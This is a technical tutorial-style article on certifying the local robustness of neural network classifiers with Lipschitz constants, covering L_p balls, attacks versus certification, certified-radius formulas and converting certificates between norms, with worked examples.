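# Certifying the Local Robustness of Neural Networks with Lipschitz Constants under L_p Norms

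## Robustness, norms and Lipschitz constants

A neural network classifier is locally robust at an input if it predicts the same class for every other input within a stated distance. Certifying local robustness means proving that this holds. One of the least computationally demanding ways to do so uses a Lipschitz constant of the network, a number that limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the use of Lipschitz constants on neural networks to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who noticed that imperceptible changes to an image could flip a deep network's prediction. Szegedy's group looked for the cause in the layers, bounded how much they could amplify a change, and found the bounds to be particularly large.

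### Classifiers, logits and ReLU layers

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the predicted class's logit minus the logit of a competing class.

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. The hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, then apply an activation function to each number separately. One of the most popular is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which maps a number z to max(0, z), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero.

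A ReLU network is piecewise linear. The activation pattern of an input is the set of ReLU units that are on for that input. The network computes the same weighted sums for all inputs with the same pattern, so each logit is a linear function plus a constant on that part of the input space. A logit's gradient can change only where some unit switches on or off.

This example uses a network small enough to work out by hand. Its input is a pair (x1, x2), and its four hidden units are relu(x1), relu(-x1), relu(x2) and relu(-x2). The first logit is their sum, which equals |x1| + |x2| because relu(x) + relu(-x) = |x|. The second logit is always 1. The network therefore predicts the second class inside the diamond with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (-1, 0) and (0, -1), and the first class outside it. The outline of the diamond is the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal. At the test input (2,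 1), the logits are 3 and 1, so the margin is 2.

### Adversarial examples and L_p balls

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies, even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly and a person would put both in the same class. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) reproduce an example in which changing one pixel made a network mistake a green traffic light for a red one.

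The size of a perturbation is usually measured with an L_p norm. For a perturbation with entries d1 to dn, and any finite p from 1 upwards, the L_p norm is (|d1|^p + ... + |dn|^p)^(1/p). The L_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L_2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L_infinity norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest absolute change. The choice of norm matters a good deal for images because a small L_infinity limit lets every pixel change a little, while a moderate L_1 limit lets a few pixels change a lot.

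The L_p ball of radius r around an input is the set of all inputs within L_p distance r of it. In two dimensions, the L_1 ball of radius 1 around (2, 1) is a diamond with corners at (1, 1), (3, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The L_2 ball is a disc whose edge passes through the same four points. The L_infinity ball is an upright square with corners at (1, 0), (3, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 2), and those four points are the midpoints of its sides. As p rises from 1 to 2, the outline expands from the diamond to the circle, and as p rises further, it approaches the square.

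The true distance from (2, 1) to the decision boundary is the radius at which a ball centered at (2, 1) first touches the boundary diamond. In L_infinity this radius is 1, and the square's lower left corner touches the diamond at (1, 0). In L_2 it is sqrt(2), and the disc touches the same point. In L_1 it is 2, and the ball's lower left edge covers a whole side of the diamond, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

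So the network is robust at (2, 1) for L_2 perturbations of size 1.2, but not for L_infinity perturbations of size 1.2, because the larger L_infinity square contains the input (0.9, 0), where the logits are 0.9 and 1. A claim of local robustness must therefore specify both the norm and the radius. Local robustness also doesn't imply correctness. As Brau and colleagues stress, a network that is confidently wrong at an input can be provably robust there, giving the same wrong answer for all nearby inputs.

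### Why attacks do not prove robustness

The obvious way to test for robustness is to attack the network. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, finds the direction in which a small change to the input would most increase the network's error, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. If the search finds an adversarial example, the network is not robust at that input. If the search fails, either the network is robust or the attack was too weak to find an example that exists, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*.

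Weak attacks have often made defences look more robust than they were. Defensive distillation, a training method meant as a defence, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that broke it every time. Zimmermann's group later devised a test for attacks themselves. They replace only the last layer of a defended network, training the new layer so that an adversarial example is certain to exist near each test input. If an attack cannot find that example, its failure against the original network is not evidence that the network is robust. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Later attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and stronger attacks broke the other two after the test flagged them. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack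 (DAWA)* (2026) describes a recent family of defences whose robustness the standard attacks still severely overestimate.

Even on an ordinary network, a good attack such as PGD can miss adversarial examples. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured how often this happens by using an optimisation solver to compute the exact robustness of several networks. One of them classified handwritten digits, under L_infinity perturbations of up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. PGD failed to break 60.78% of the test images, but only 51.02% were robust, so PGD missed an existing adversarial example for nearly one image in ten.

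The gap can be deliberately widened. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen points and resist attack everywhere else. In total, 206 planted adversarial examples escaped both PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. On the two networks where the team measured this distance, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5, so a search can easily step over the thin region of error.

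### Soundness, completeness and certified accuracy

A certifier proves that no adversarial example exists within a given radius of an input, rather than searching for one. A single adversarial example inside that radius therefore refutes the certificate. By contrast, Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one more adversarial example does not contradict a figure for accuracy under attack, because the figure already allows for failures.

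A certifier is sound if every input it certifies is robust, and complete if it also certifies every robust input. Users cannot do without soundness, and the field's annual competition reflects this in its scoring rules, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A typical task consists of an image classifier, one image, a radius and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

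An implementation of a sound verification method may still be unsound. When Zhou and colleagues ran four well-known verifiers on their networks, three wrongly certified robustness for inputs with a planted adversarial example. Two of the three shared a software library that gave correct bounds for average-pooling layers only when the pooling window and its step had the same size. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

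An incomplete certifier leaves some robust inputs undecided. This is less harmful than unsoundness because it never produces a false certificate. Certification with Lipschitz constants is incomplete. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some inputs undecided, as Tjeng and colleagues observe, so the distinction is less sharp than the definitions suggest.

The certified radius of an input is a distance within which the certifier has proved that the prediction does not change. It can never exceed the true distance to the decision boundary. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at a stated radius. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For the digit classifier with 60.78% accuracy under PGD and 51.02% true robust accuracy by exact computation,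 the best earlier incomplete method had certified 37.51%. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean either a fragile network or a loose proof.

### Lipschitz constants and the dual exponent

Let f be a function with a single number as its output, such as one logit or the difference between two logits. K_p is a Lipschitz constant of f for the L_p norm if, for every two inputs x and x',

|f(x) - f(x')| ≤ K_p × (L_p distance between x and x').

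Any number larger than a valid Lipschitz constant is also valid, and the smallest valid number is the true constant. A global constant holds for all pairs of inputs, while a local constant holds only for pairs inside a stated region. For example, relu(z) has a global constant of 1, but its local constant is 0 where z is negative because its output doesn't change there. A certificate at one input only requires a constant that is valid on the ball around that input.

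For a linear function f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the true constant follows from asking how an adversary would best spend a perturbation of size r:

- Under L_infinity each coordinate may move by r. The worst perturbation moves both, each in the direction of its weight's sign, and the output changes by r(|w1| + |w2|), which is r times the L_1 norm of the weights.
- Under L_1 the coordinates share a budget of r. The worst perturbation spends all of it on the coordinate with the larger weight, and the output changes by r times the L_infinity norm of the weights.
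- Under L_2 the worst perturbation points along the weights themselves, and the output changes by r times their L_2 norm.

In general, the L_q norm of the weights determines sensitivity to L_p perturbations, where q is the dual exponent of p, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The exponents 1 and infinity are dual to each other, and 2 is its own dual.

On each piece of a ReLU network the gradient, the list of the output's slopes in each input direction, plays the part of the weights. Now go in a straight line from x to x'. The line crosses a finite number of pieces. Along each stretch the output changes by at most the L_q norm of the local gradient times the L_p length of the stretch, and the lengths add up to the distance from x to x'. No pair of inputs can therefore beat the piece with the largest gradient norm, and two inputs inside that piece, set apart in the worst direction, reach it exactly.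 So for a ReLU network with a scalar output,

K_p = the largest L_q norm of the gradient over all linear pieces.

The local Lipschitz constant on a ball depends only on the pieces that overlap the ball's interior. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves a general form of this result for several outputs and arbitrary norms.

The gradient does not exist on the creases between pieces, but Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021) explain in *LipBaB* that leaving out the creases does not change the constant. Software can still compute the gradient incorrectly, as Jordan and Dimakis show with the function 2x - relu(x) + relu(-x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a standard deep learning library, takes the slope of relu at zero to be 0, so it computes a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis also prove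 that such errors cannot occur for almost all choices of a network's weights.

In the example network, the units relu(x1) and relu(x2) are on at (2, 1) and the other two are off. The first logit there is x1 + x2, and its gradient is (1, 1). The second logit is constant, so the difference between the logits has the same gradient. In the other three quadrants the gradients are (-1, 1), (-1, -1) and (1, -1), which differ only in sign and so have the same norms. The true constants follow directly:

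| Norm of the perturbation | Dual exponent q | L_q norm of (1, 1) | True constant | True distance from (2, 1) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | infinity | max(1, 1) | K_1 = 1 | 2 |
| L_2 | 2 | sqrt(1² + 1²) | K_2 = sqrt(2) | sqrt(2) |
| L_infinity | 1 | 1 + 1 | K_infinity = 2 | 1 |

The global and local constants of this network are equal because every piece has the same gradient norms. This simplifies the example but is not typical.

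A network with thousands of units has too many linear pieces to list them all and read off their gradients. Certifying an input therefore requires a sound upper bound on the Lipschitz constant K and a margin large enough, relative to that bound, to give a useful radius. An overestimate of K only shrinks the certified radius, but an underestimate, such as the largest gradient norm in a sample of inputs, can make the certificate false.

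## From a Lipschitz constant to an output range and a certified radius

### The output interval

Take a scalar output f, an input x, and a constant K_p that is valid on the L_p ball of radius e around x. Every input x' in the ball lies within distance e of x, so

|f(x') - f(x)| ≤ K_p × (L_p distance between x and x') ≤ K_p × e.

Every value of f on the ball therefore lies in the interval

[f(x) - K_p e, f(x) + K_p e].

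Once K_p is known, computing this interval takes one evaluation of the network and one multiplication. Huang and colleagues use the same formula to compute an output range from a Lipschitz constant, then use that range to check robustness.

In the example network, the first logit is |x1| + |x2| and K_2 = sqrt(2). At (2, 1) the logit is 3, so for e = 0.5 the interval is 3 plus or minus 0.707, or [2.293, 3.707]. This is exactly the true range, because the whole disc lies in the quadrant where the logit equals x1 + x2, and steps of length 0.5 in the directions (1, 1) and (-1, -1) reach the upper and lower ends.

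The interval always contains the true range, but it may be wider. Overestimating K_p widens it, but it can be too wide even when K_p is exact. At the input (0, 3), the first logit and the constant are again 3 and sqrt(2), so the formula gives the same interval, [2.293, 3.707], but the true range on the disc is [2.5, 3.707]. Moving x1 away from 0 in either direction increases |x1|, so the logit can fall no faster than 1 per unit of distance, although it can rise at the full rate of sqrt(2). The interval is exact only if the output can rise and fall by the same amount and can keep changing at the maximum rate all the way to the edge of the ball.

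### Separate intervals for each logit

Let c be the predicted class at x, and let margin_j = f_c(x) - f_j(x) be its margin over class j. The simplest certificate computes an interval for each logit, using that logit's own constant. If the lower end of class c's interval is above the upper end of every other interval, no input in the ball can change the prediction. Solving for e shows that the prediction is safe at every distance below

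the smallest, over j, of margin_j / (constant of f_c + constant of f_j).

In the example, the second logit is always 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. The first logit's interval at (2, 1) stays above 1 until e reaches 2 / sqrt(2) = 1.414, which is the true L_2 distance to the decision boundary.

Separate intervals work less well when the logits move together. Suppose the example network's output layer is changed so that it adds x1 to both logits. The difference between the logits stays the same at every input, so the predictions and the decision boundary don't change. But the first logit now has the gradient (2, 1) at the test input and an L_2 constant of sqrt(5), while the second has a constant of 1. The certified radius drops from 1.414 to 2 / (2.236 + 1) = 0.618 because the calculation combines the first logit's maximum rate of decrease with the second's maximum rate of increase, although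 no single perturbation produces both.

### One constant for the whole logit vector

A network can also have one constant for all its logits at once. K_p is then a number such that the L_p norm of the change in the logit vector is at most K_p times the L_p distance between the inputs. Write margin, without an index, for the smallest of the margins, the one over the runner-up. The certified radius is

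margin / (2^(1-1/p) × K_p).

The proof in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, needs only elementary steps:

1. Suppose a perturbation changes the prediction from c to j. Let u be the amount by which logit c falls and v the amount by which logit j rises. The two logits have to meet, so u + v is at least the margin.
2. The L_p norm of the change in the logit vector is at least (|u|^p + |v|^p)^(1/p), because ignoring the other logits can only make the norm smaller.
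3. For a given sum u + v, this quantity is smallest when the two logits meet halfway, with u = v = margin/2. Its value there is 2^(1/p) × margin/2, which equals margin / 2^(1-1/p).
4. The Lipschitz property limits the change in the logit vector to K_p times the size of the perturbation. The perturbation must therefore be at least margin / (2^(1-1/p) × K_p).

The factor 2^(1-1/p) is 1 for p = 1, sqrt(2) for p = 2 and 2 for p = infinity. In L_1, the absolute changes in the two logits sum to at most K_1 e, so the gap between them can shrink by at most K_1 e. In L_infinity, each logit can change by up to K_infinity e, so the gap can shrink by up to 2K_infinity e if they move in opposite directions.

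The same factor appears in the literature in several equivalent forms. Brau and colleagues divide by 2^(1/q), where q is the dual exponent. Zhang's group multiplies by 2^(1/p)/2, and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) multiplies by 2^((1-p)/p). Both Brau's and Zhang's groups cite *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) for a proof.

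Zhang and colleagues also show that nobody can improve the factor using the Lipschitz constant alone, because some function with the same constant and the same margin reaches a tie at exactly the certified radius. A particular network may still be robust at a much larger radius. The original example has a vector constant of sqrt(2) in L_2, so the certificate at (2, 1) is 2 / (sqrt(2) × sqrt(2)) = 1, although no perturbation shorter than 1.414 can change the prediction. At e = 1 the bound allows the logits to move from (3, 1) to (2, 2), a change of length sqrt(2), but the network can never produce that output because its second logit is always 1. Massena and colleagues describe this as the general source of pessimism in such bounds, since the ball of permitted output changes includes changes that no permitted input can cause.

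The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant K_p. Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies both the margin and K_p by 10, so the radius doesn't change. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless K_p is known.

A constant for the whole vector limits how many outputs can change together, which separate constants do not. Massena's group uses this for semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They first compute a certified radius for each pixel. An L_2 attack of size e can change a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most e². If three pixels have radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, an attack of size 0.5 can change at most two of them, because the two smallest squares, 0.09 and 0.16, already add up to 0.5² = 0.25. Sorting the pixels by radius and adding up their squared radii from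 the smallest gives the worst case for the whole image. The group reports computing such certificates in under 0.1 seconds on street scenes of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

### One constant for each margin

The difference f_c - f_j is itself a scalar function, so it has a Lipschitz constant of its own. Call it K_(p,j). The margin over class j stays positive as long as K_(p,j) × e is less than margin_j, so the certified radius is

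the smallest, over j, of margin_j / K_(p,j).

The class that determines this radius need not be the runner-up. For example, a runner-up that trails by 2 with a constant of 1 cannot overtake the predicted class within a distance of 2, but a third class that trails by 3 with a constant of 3 is ruled out only within a distance of 1, so the third class determines the radius.

With exact constants, this certificate is never worse than the other two. The margin f_c - f_j can change by at most the change in f_c plus the change in f_j, so K_(p,j) is at most the sum of the two logits' constants, which is the denominator for separate intervals. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) compares K_(p,j) with a single vector constant using Hölder's inequality, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the L_p norm of one times the L_q norm of the other. The margin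 is the dot product of the logit vector and a vector with 1 for class c, -1 for class j and 0 elsewhere. The L_q norm of that second vector is 2^(1/q), or 2^(1-1/p), so K_(p,j) is at most 2^(1-1/p) × K_p.

The table gives the certified radii at (2, 1) for the original example and for the version with x1 added to both logits.

| Certificate | L_1 | L_2 | L_infinity | L_2, with x1 added to both logits |
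|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate interval for each logit | 2 | 1.414 | 1 | 0.618 |
| One constant for the logit vector | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.586 |
| One constant for each margin | 2 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 |
| True distance to the boundary | 2 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 |

In L_1 and L_2, either of the first two rows can give the larger certified radius. If the two logits are x1 and x2, every constant is 1, and in L_2 separate intervals give a radius of margin/2 while the vector constant gives margin/sqrt(2). In L_infinity, the exact vector constant is the largest of the individual logits' constants, so it never gives a larger radius than separate intervals.

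Even with exact constants for each margin, the certificate may be smaller than the true distance to the boundary. At the input (0, 3) the margin is 2 and the certificate is again 1.414, but the nearest point of the boundary is the corner (0, 1), at a distance of 2. The certificate equals the true distance only if the margin falls at the maximum rate along a straight path to the boundary.

The guarantee that this form is at least as good also depends on the constants being exact. In practice they are upper bounds, and a loose bound on K_(p,j) may certify less than a tight bound on the vector constant. This form also requires more constants. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, although certifying one prediction needs only the 999 that include the predicted class.

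### The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko

All these certificates need a constant that is valid on the ball being certified. If the constant is local, its region has to be chosen before the certified radius is known. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, deal with this in a theorem about classifiers whose logits are continuously differentiable. For a trial radius R, let G_j(R) be the largest L_q norm of the gradient of f_c - f_j anywhere in the L_p ball of radius R around x. The prediction does not change for any perturbation whose L_p norm is at most

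the largest value, over all R > 0, of min(R, smallest over j of margin_j / G_j(R)).

The proof uses the straight line from x to the perturbed input, as in the earlier argument for ReLU networks. Along this line, the margin can fall by at most the L_p norm of the perturbation times the largest L_q norm of the gradient. If the perturbation's norm is at most R, the line stays inside the ball and the gradient norm is at most G_j(R). The perturbation's norm must then be at least margin_j / G_j(R) to reduce the margin to zero. A perturbation with norm larger than R may leave the ball, where the gradient bound no longer applies, so the theorem cannot certify a radius larger than R.

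For example, suppose the margin of a function of one variable is 1 at x, falls by 0.25 per unit of distance up to a distance of 2, and then falls by 4 per unit, reaching zero at 2.125. The global Lipschitz constant is 4, which certifies a radius of only 0.25. With R = 2, the local constant is 0.25, and dividing the margin by it gives 4, which would be a false certificate. Limiting the radius to R gives 2, which is correct and close to the true distance. With any larger R, the ball includes some of the steep part, so the local constant rises to 4 and the certified radius falls back to 0.25.

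This function has a crease where its slope changes, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumption, and neither does a ReLU network. The argument for linear pieces still covers both. Hein and Andriushchenko used a smooth approximation of ReLU in their experiments.

They chose local constants because the logits of an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them. A global constant would reflect only the sharp transitions, however far away from x they were. In their experiments, local constants for the margins were up to eight times smaller than the bounds obtained from global constants for the individual logits. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the theorem gives the exact distance to the boundary. If inputs are restricted, for instance to brightness values between 0 and 1, the maximum in G_j(R) need only be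 taken over the valid part of the ball.

### What a failed check means

If the required radius is larger than the certified one, the result is "unknown". When the intervals overlap, the bounds don't rule out a change of prediction, but they don't identify an input that causes one.

In the example network, the check that uses one Lipschitz constant for the logit vector fails at (2, 1) for perturbations of size 1.2 in both L_2 and L_infinity, although the network is robust to the L_2 perturbations and not to the L_infinity ones. A user therefore cannot tell from a failed check whether the network is robust. To find out, the user can search for an adversarial example with an attack, or try to prove robustness with a smaller constant or a more precise verifier.

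### Splitting the region

A third option keeps the constant but splits the region into smaller pieces. For relu(z) with z between -1 and 1, the value at the midpoint is 0 and the constant is 1, so the formula gives the interval [-1, 1], whereas the true range is [0, 1]. If we split the region in half and apply the formula at the midpoint of each half, the left half gives [-0.5, 0.5] and the right half gives [0, 1]. Together they cover [-0.5, 1], so the error at the lower end has halved, and it halves again each time we split every piece in two. Recomputing the constant on each piece would help even more. On the left half relu is 0, so its local constant is 0 and the interval there is exact.

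An interval computed on a piece of radius r overshoots the true range by at most K_p × r at either end, because the true range includes the value at the centre of the piece. Pieces of radius t / K_p therefore keep the error to at most t.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, turn this into an optimisation method that splits only where it needs to. To find the minimum of an output w over one varying input, the method evaluates w at a few points. From each point y it draws two lines that fall away with slope K, and w cannot lie below them. The highest of these lines at each position form a sawtooth curve underneath w. Between neighbouring points a and b, the lowest point of the sawtooth has the height

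(w(a) + w(b))/2 - K(b - a)/2.

The lowest tooth is a lower bound on the minimum, and the smallest value evaluated so far is an upper bound. The method evaluates w at the lowest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two shallower ones, and repeats until the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance of each other. It bounds the maximum the same way.

For several inputs, the searches are nested. The outer search varies the first input, and each of its evaluations requires a complete search over the remaining inputs. The method only evaluates the network and doesn't translate it into constraints, so the number of neurons affects little more than the time per evaluation. On a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and two inputs, the method took 1.8 seconds on a notebook computer. SHERLOCK, a verifier that relies on an optimisation solver, had taken almost eight minutes on a more powerful machine, and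 another verifier, Reluplex, had timed out.

Ruan and colleagues also analysed classifiers with up to 19 layers on 14-by-14-pixel images of handwritten digits. They let eight pixels take any brightness and kept the others fixed. For one image of a zero, they proved that the network's confidence in the correct class, originally 99.95%, could not fall below 74.36%. Because the confidences add up to 100%, no other class could overtake the correct class.

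The bounds are guaranteed only if K is a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from the start. To speed up the search, Ruan's group suggests estimating K along the way, by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points by a factor greater than 1. They argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the points fill the region. But an actual search stops after finitely many points and may have missed a narrow, steep stretch between two of them, in which case the estimate could be too low and the bounds invalid.

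The number of evaluations needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary. If a search over one input needs ten evaluations, nested searches need 100 for two inputs and 100 million for eight. Ruan's group reduces this number with an adaptive rule that works on the most promising subproblems first, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and they relate the difficulty to the number of inputs varied rather than the number of neurons. An L_p ball around an image normally lets every pixel vary, so a 14 by 14 image has 196 varying inputs and, at ten evaluations per input, nested searches would need 10^196 evaluations.

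## Moving a certificate from one norm to another

A Lipschitz constant for the L_p norm gives a certified radius in the same norm, but users often want a guarantee in a norm for which the network has no small, known constant. For example, many networks are designed to have a small Lipschitz constant in L_2, while many robustness tests use L_infinity. A certified radius in one norm always implies a radius in every other norm, but for images the new radius can be very small.

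### How the norms compare

Let d be the number of inputs, and let p and s be two exponents with p smaller than s. (The letter q still stands for the dual exponent of p.) Every perturbation v satisfies

L_s norm of v ≤ L_p norm of v ≤ d^(1/p - 1/s) × (L_s norm of v).

To prove the left-hand inequality, we rescale v so that its L_p norm is 1. Every entry then has absolute value at most 1. A number between 0 and 1 does not grow when we raise it to a higher power, so the sum of |v_i|^s is at most the sum of |v_i|^p, which is 1. The L_s norm is therefore at most 1. The two norms are equal if v has only one non-zero entry.

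The right-hand inequality follows from Hölder's inequality, applied to the list of numbers |v_i|^p and a list of d ones, with the exponent s/p and its dual:

sum of |v_i|^p ≤ (sum of |v_i|^s)^(p/s) × d^(1 - p/s).

Taking the p-th root of both sides gives the result. The two sides are equal if all entries of v have the same absolute value. If s is infinity, the proof is shorter, because each of the d terms |v_i|^p is at most the p-th power of the largest |v_i|.

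The factor d^(1/p - 1/s) is sqrt(d) between L_2 and L_infinity, sqrt(d) again between L_1 and L_2, and d between L_1 and L_infinity.

### Rules for radii and constants

Suppose a certifier has proved an L_p radius of r.

- For any exponent smaller than p, the radius is still r. Lowering the exponent can only increase a perturbation's norm, so every perturbation within r in the new norm is also within r in L_p.
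- For a larger exponent s, divide r by d^(1/p - 1/s). A perturbation whose L_s norm is at most r / d^(1/p - 1/s) has an L_p norm of at most r.

Lipschitz constants change in the opposite direction from radii. A valid K_p is also valid for any smaller exponent, and for a larger exponent s, d^(1/p - 1/s) × K_p is a valid K_s. Dividing the margin by the converted constant gives the same result as converting the radius, so only one of the two needs converting.

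In the example network, the certified L_2 radius at (2, 1) is sqrt(2). With d = 2, the certified L_infinity radius is sqrt(2) / sqrt(2) = 1, which is the true L_infinity distance to the boundary. The certified L_1 radius is still sqrt(2), although the true L_1 distance is 2.

### When conversion loses nothing

The gradient explains why one conversion was exact and the other was not. For a linear classifier, the exact radius is the margin divided by the L_2 norm of the gradient in L_2, and by its L_1 norm in L_infinity, as *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) sets out. Converting the L_2 radius to L_infinity gives the margin divided by sqrt(d) times the L_2 norm. The true L_infinity radius is larger than this by a factor of

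sqrt(d) × (L_2 norm of the gradient) / (L_1 norm of the gradient).

If all entries of the gradient have the same size, the factor is 1 and conversion loses nothing. If only one entry is non-zero, the two norms are equal and the factor is sqrt(d). Converting from L_2 to L_1 leaves the radius unchanged. The true L_1 radius is this radius multiplied by the ratio of the gradient's L_2 norm to the size of its largest entry. That ratio is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and sqrt(d) if all entries have the same size. The example network's gradient is (1, 1), so the first conversion loses nothing and the conversion from L_2 to L_1 loses the maximum.

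The table gives both factors for a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs.

| Gradient | Loss from L_2 to L_infinity | Loss from L_2 to L_1 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries the same size | 1 | 55.4 |
| Entries drawn at random from a normal distribution | about 1.25 | about 15 |
| 31 entries the same size, the rest zero | 10 | 5.6 |
| One non-zero entry | 55.4 | 1 |

For a ReLU network, the same comparison holds on each linear piece. Conversion can lose more if the piece with the largest L_2 gradient norm is not the one with the largest L_1 gradient norm.

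The second row shows that conversion to L_infinity can work well without a perfectly even gradient. A tiny converted radius may therefore be close to the true radius, because an L_infinity perturbation that changes every input slightly has a large L_2 norm.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the predictions, which gives L_2 certificates that hold with high probability. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) states that converting these certificates through norm inequalities gives state-of-the-art results in L_infinity. But three theoretical papers from 2020 showed that smoothing cannot avoid the sqrt(d) loss in the worst case, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes the L_infinity radii as inherently small.

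### Radii for real images

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of colour images with 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072 and sqrt(d) is about 55.4. For ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels, d = 150,528 and sqrt(d) is about 388. The radii below assume colour values between 0 and 1.

| Images | Certified radius | Converted radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 in L_2 | 0.65/255 in L_infinity |
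| CIFAR-10 | 1.739 in L_2 | 8/255 in L_infinity |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 in L_1 | 0.072 in L_2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 in L_1 | 0.33/255 in L_infinity |
| ImageNet | 1 in L_2 | 0.66/255 in L_infinity |

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255. An L_infinity radius of 0.65/255 is smaller than that, so the ball contains no ordinary image except the original. The L_2 certificate it came from, with a radius of 36/255, is more useful. Changing n values by one step each gives an L_2 norm of sqrt(n)/255, so this certificate covers every way of changing up to 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one step. Covering one-step changes to all 3,072 would require an L_2 radius of 0.217.

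A common L_infinity test on CIFAR-10 uses a radius of 8/255. Certifying that radius by conversion from L_2 requires an L_2 radius of 1.739, or about 443/255. *Improved deterministic l_2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) reports a network whose certified robust accuracy is 59.04% at an L_2 radius of 36/255 and 32.87% at 108/255. The conversion would need a radius about four times the larger of these.

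L_1 certificates also shrink when converted to L_2. An L_1 radius of 4 becomes an L_2 radius of 18/255, half the smaller of the two radii that Singla and colleagues certified. They therefore treat earlier L_1 certificates as not directly applicable to L_2 attacks.

### Converting once, at the input

A network with several layers offers several places to convert, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and an L_2 constant of 1 for each of its three layers. The whole network then has an L_2 constant of at most 1. Converting once, at the input, gives an L_infinity constant of sqrt(3,072), or 55.4. If we instead convert each layer's constant to L_infinity and multiply the results, we get

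sqrt(3,072) × sqrt(1,000) × sqrt(1,000) = about 55,400,

and the certified radius is 1,000 times smaller.

The extra loss comes from discarding information between layers. After the first layer, the L_2 bound limits how far all hidden units can move together. Converting it to L_infinity keeps only a limit for each unit separately, so the calculation for the next layer has to allow for all 1,000 units moving by the full amount at once, which the L_2 bound had ruled out. (Computing each layer's L_infinity constant directly from its weights avoids the conversion, but has losses of its own.)

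Even modest factors grow quickly when multiplied across layers. In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) studied networks in which each unit computes the L_p distance between its input and a stored vector. Such a layer with n inputs has an L_infinity constant of n^(1/p). With p = 8 and up to 5,120 inputs per layer, this constant is less than 3, but the bound over six layers reaches about 568. Converting later would not have helped much here, because the group found in experiments that the bound was relatively tight.

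### Converting the output norm

A constant for the whole logit vector also depends on the norm used for the output. The certificate that Brau and colleagues give has the same L_p norm on both sides, but the proof works for any pair of norms. If K limits the L_b norm of the change in the logits per unit of L_p distance between the inputs, the certified L_p radius is

margin / (2^(1-1/b) × K).

The exponent b in the factor belongs to the output norm because the factor comes from the two competing logits.

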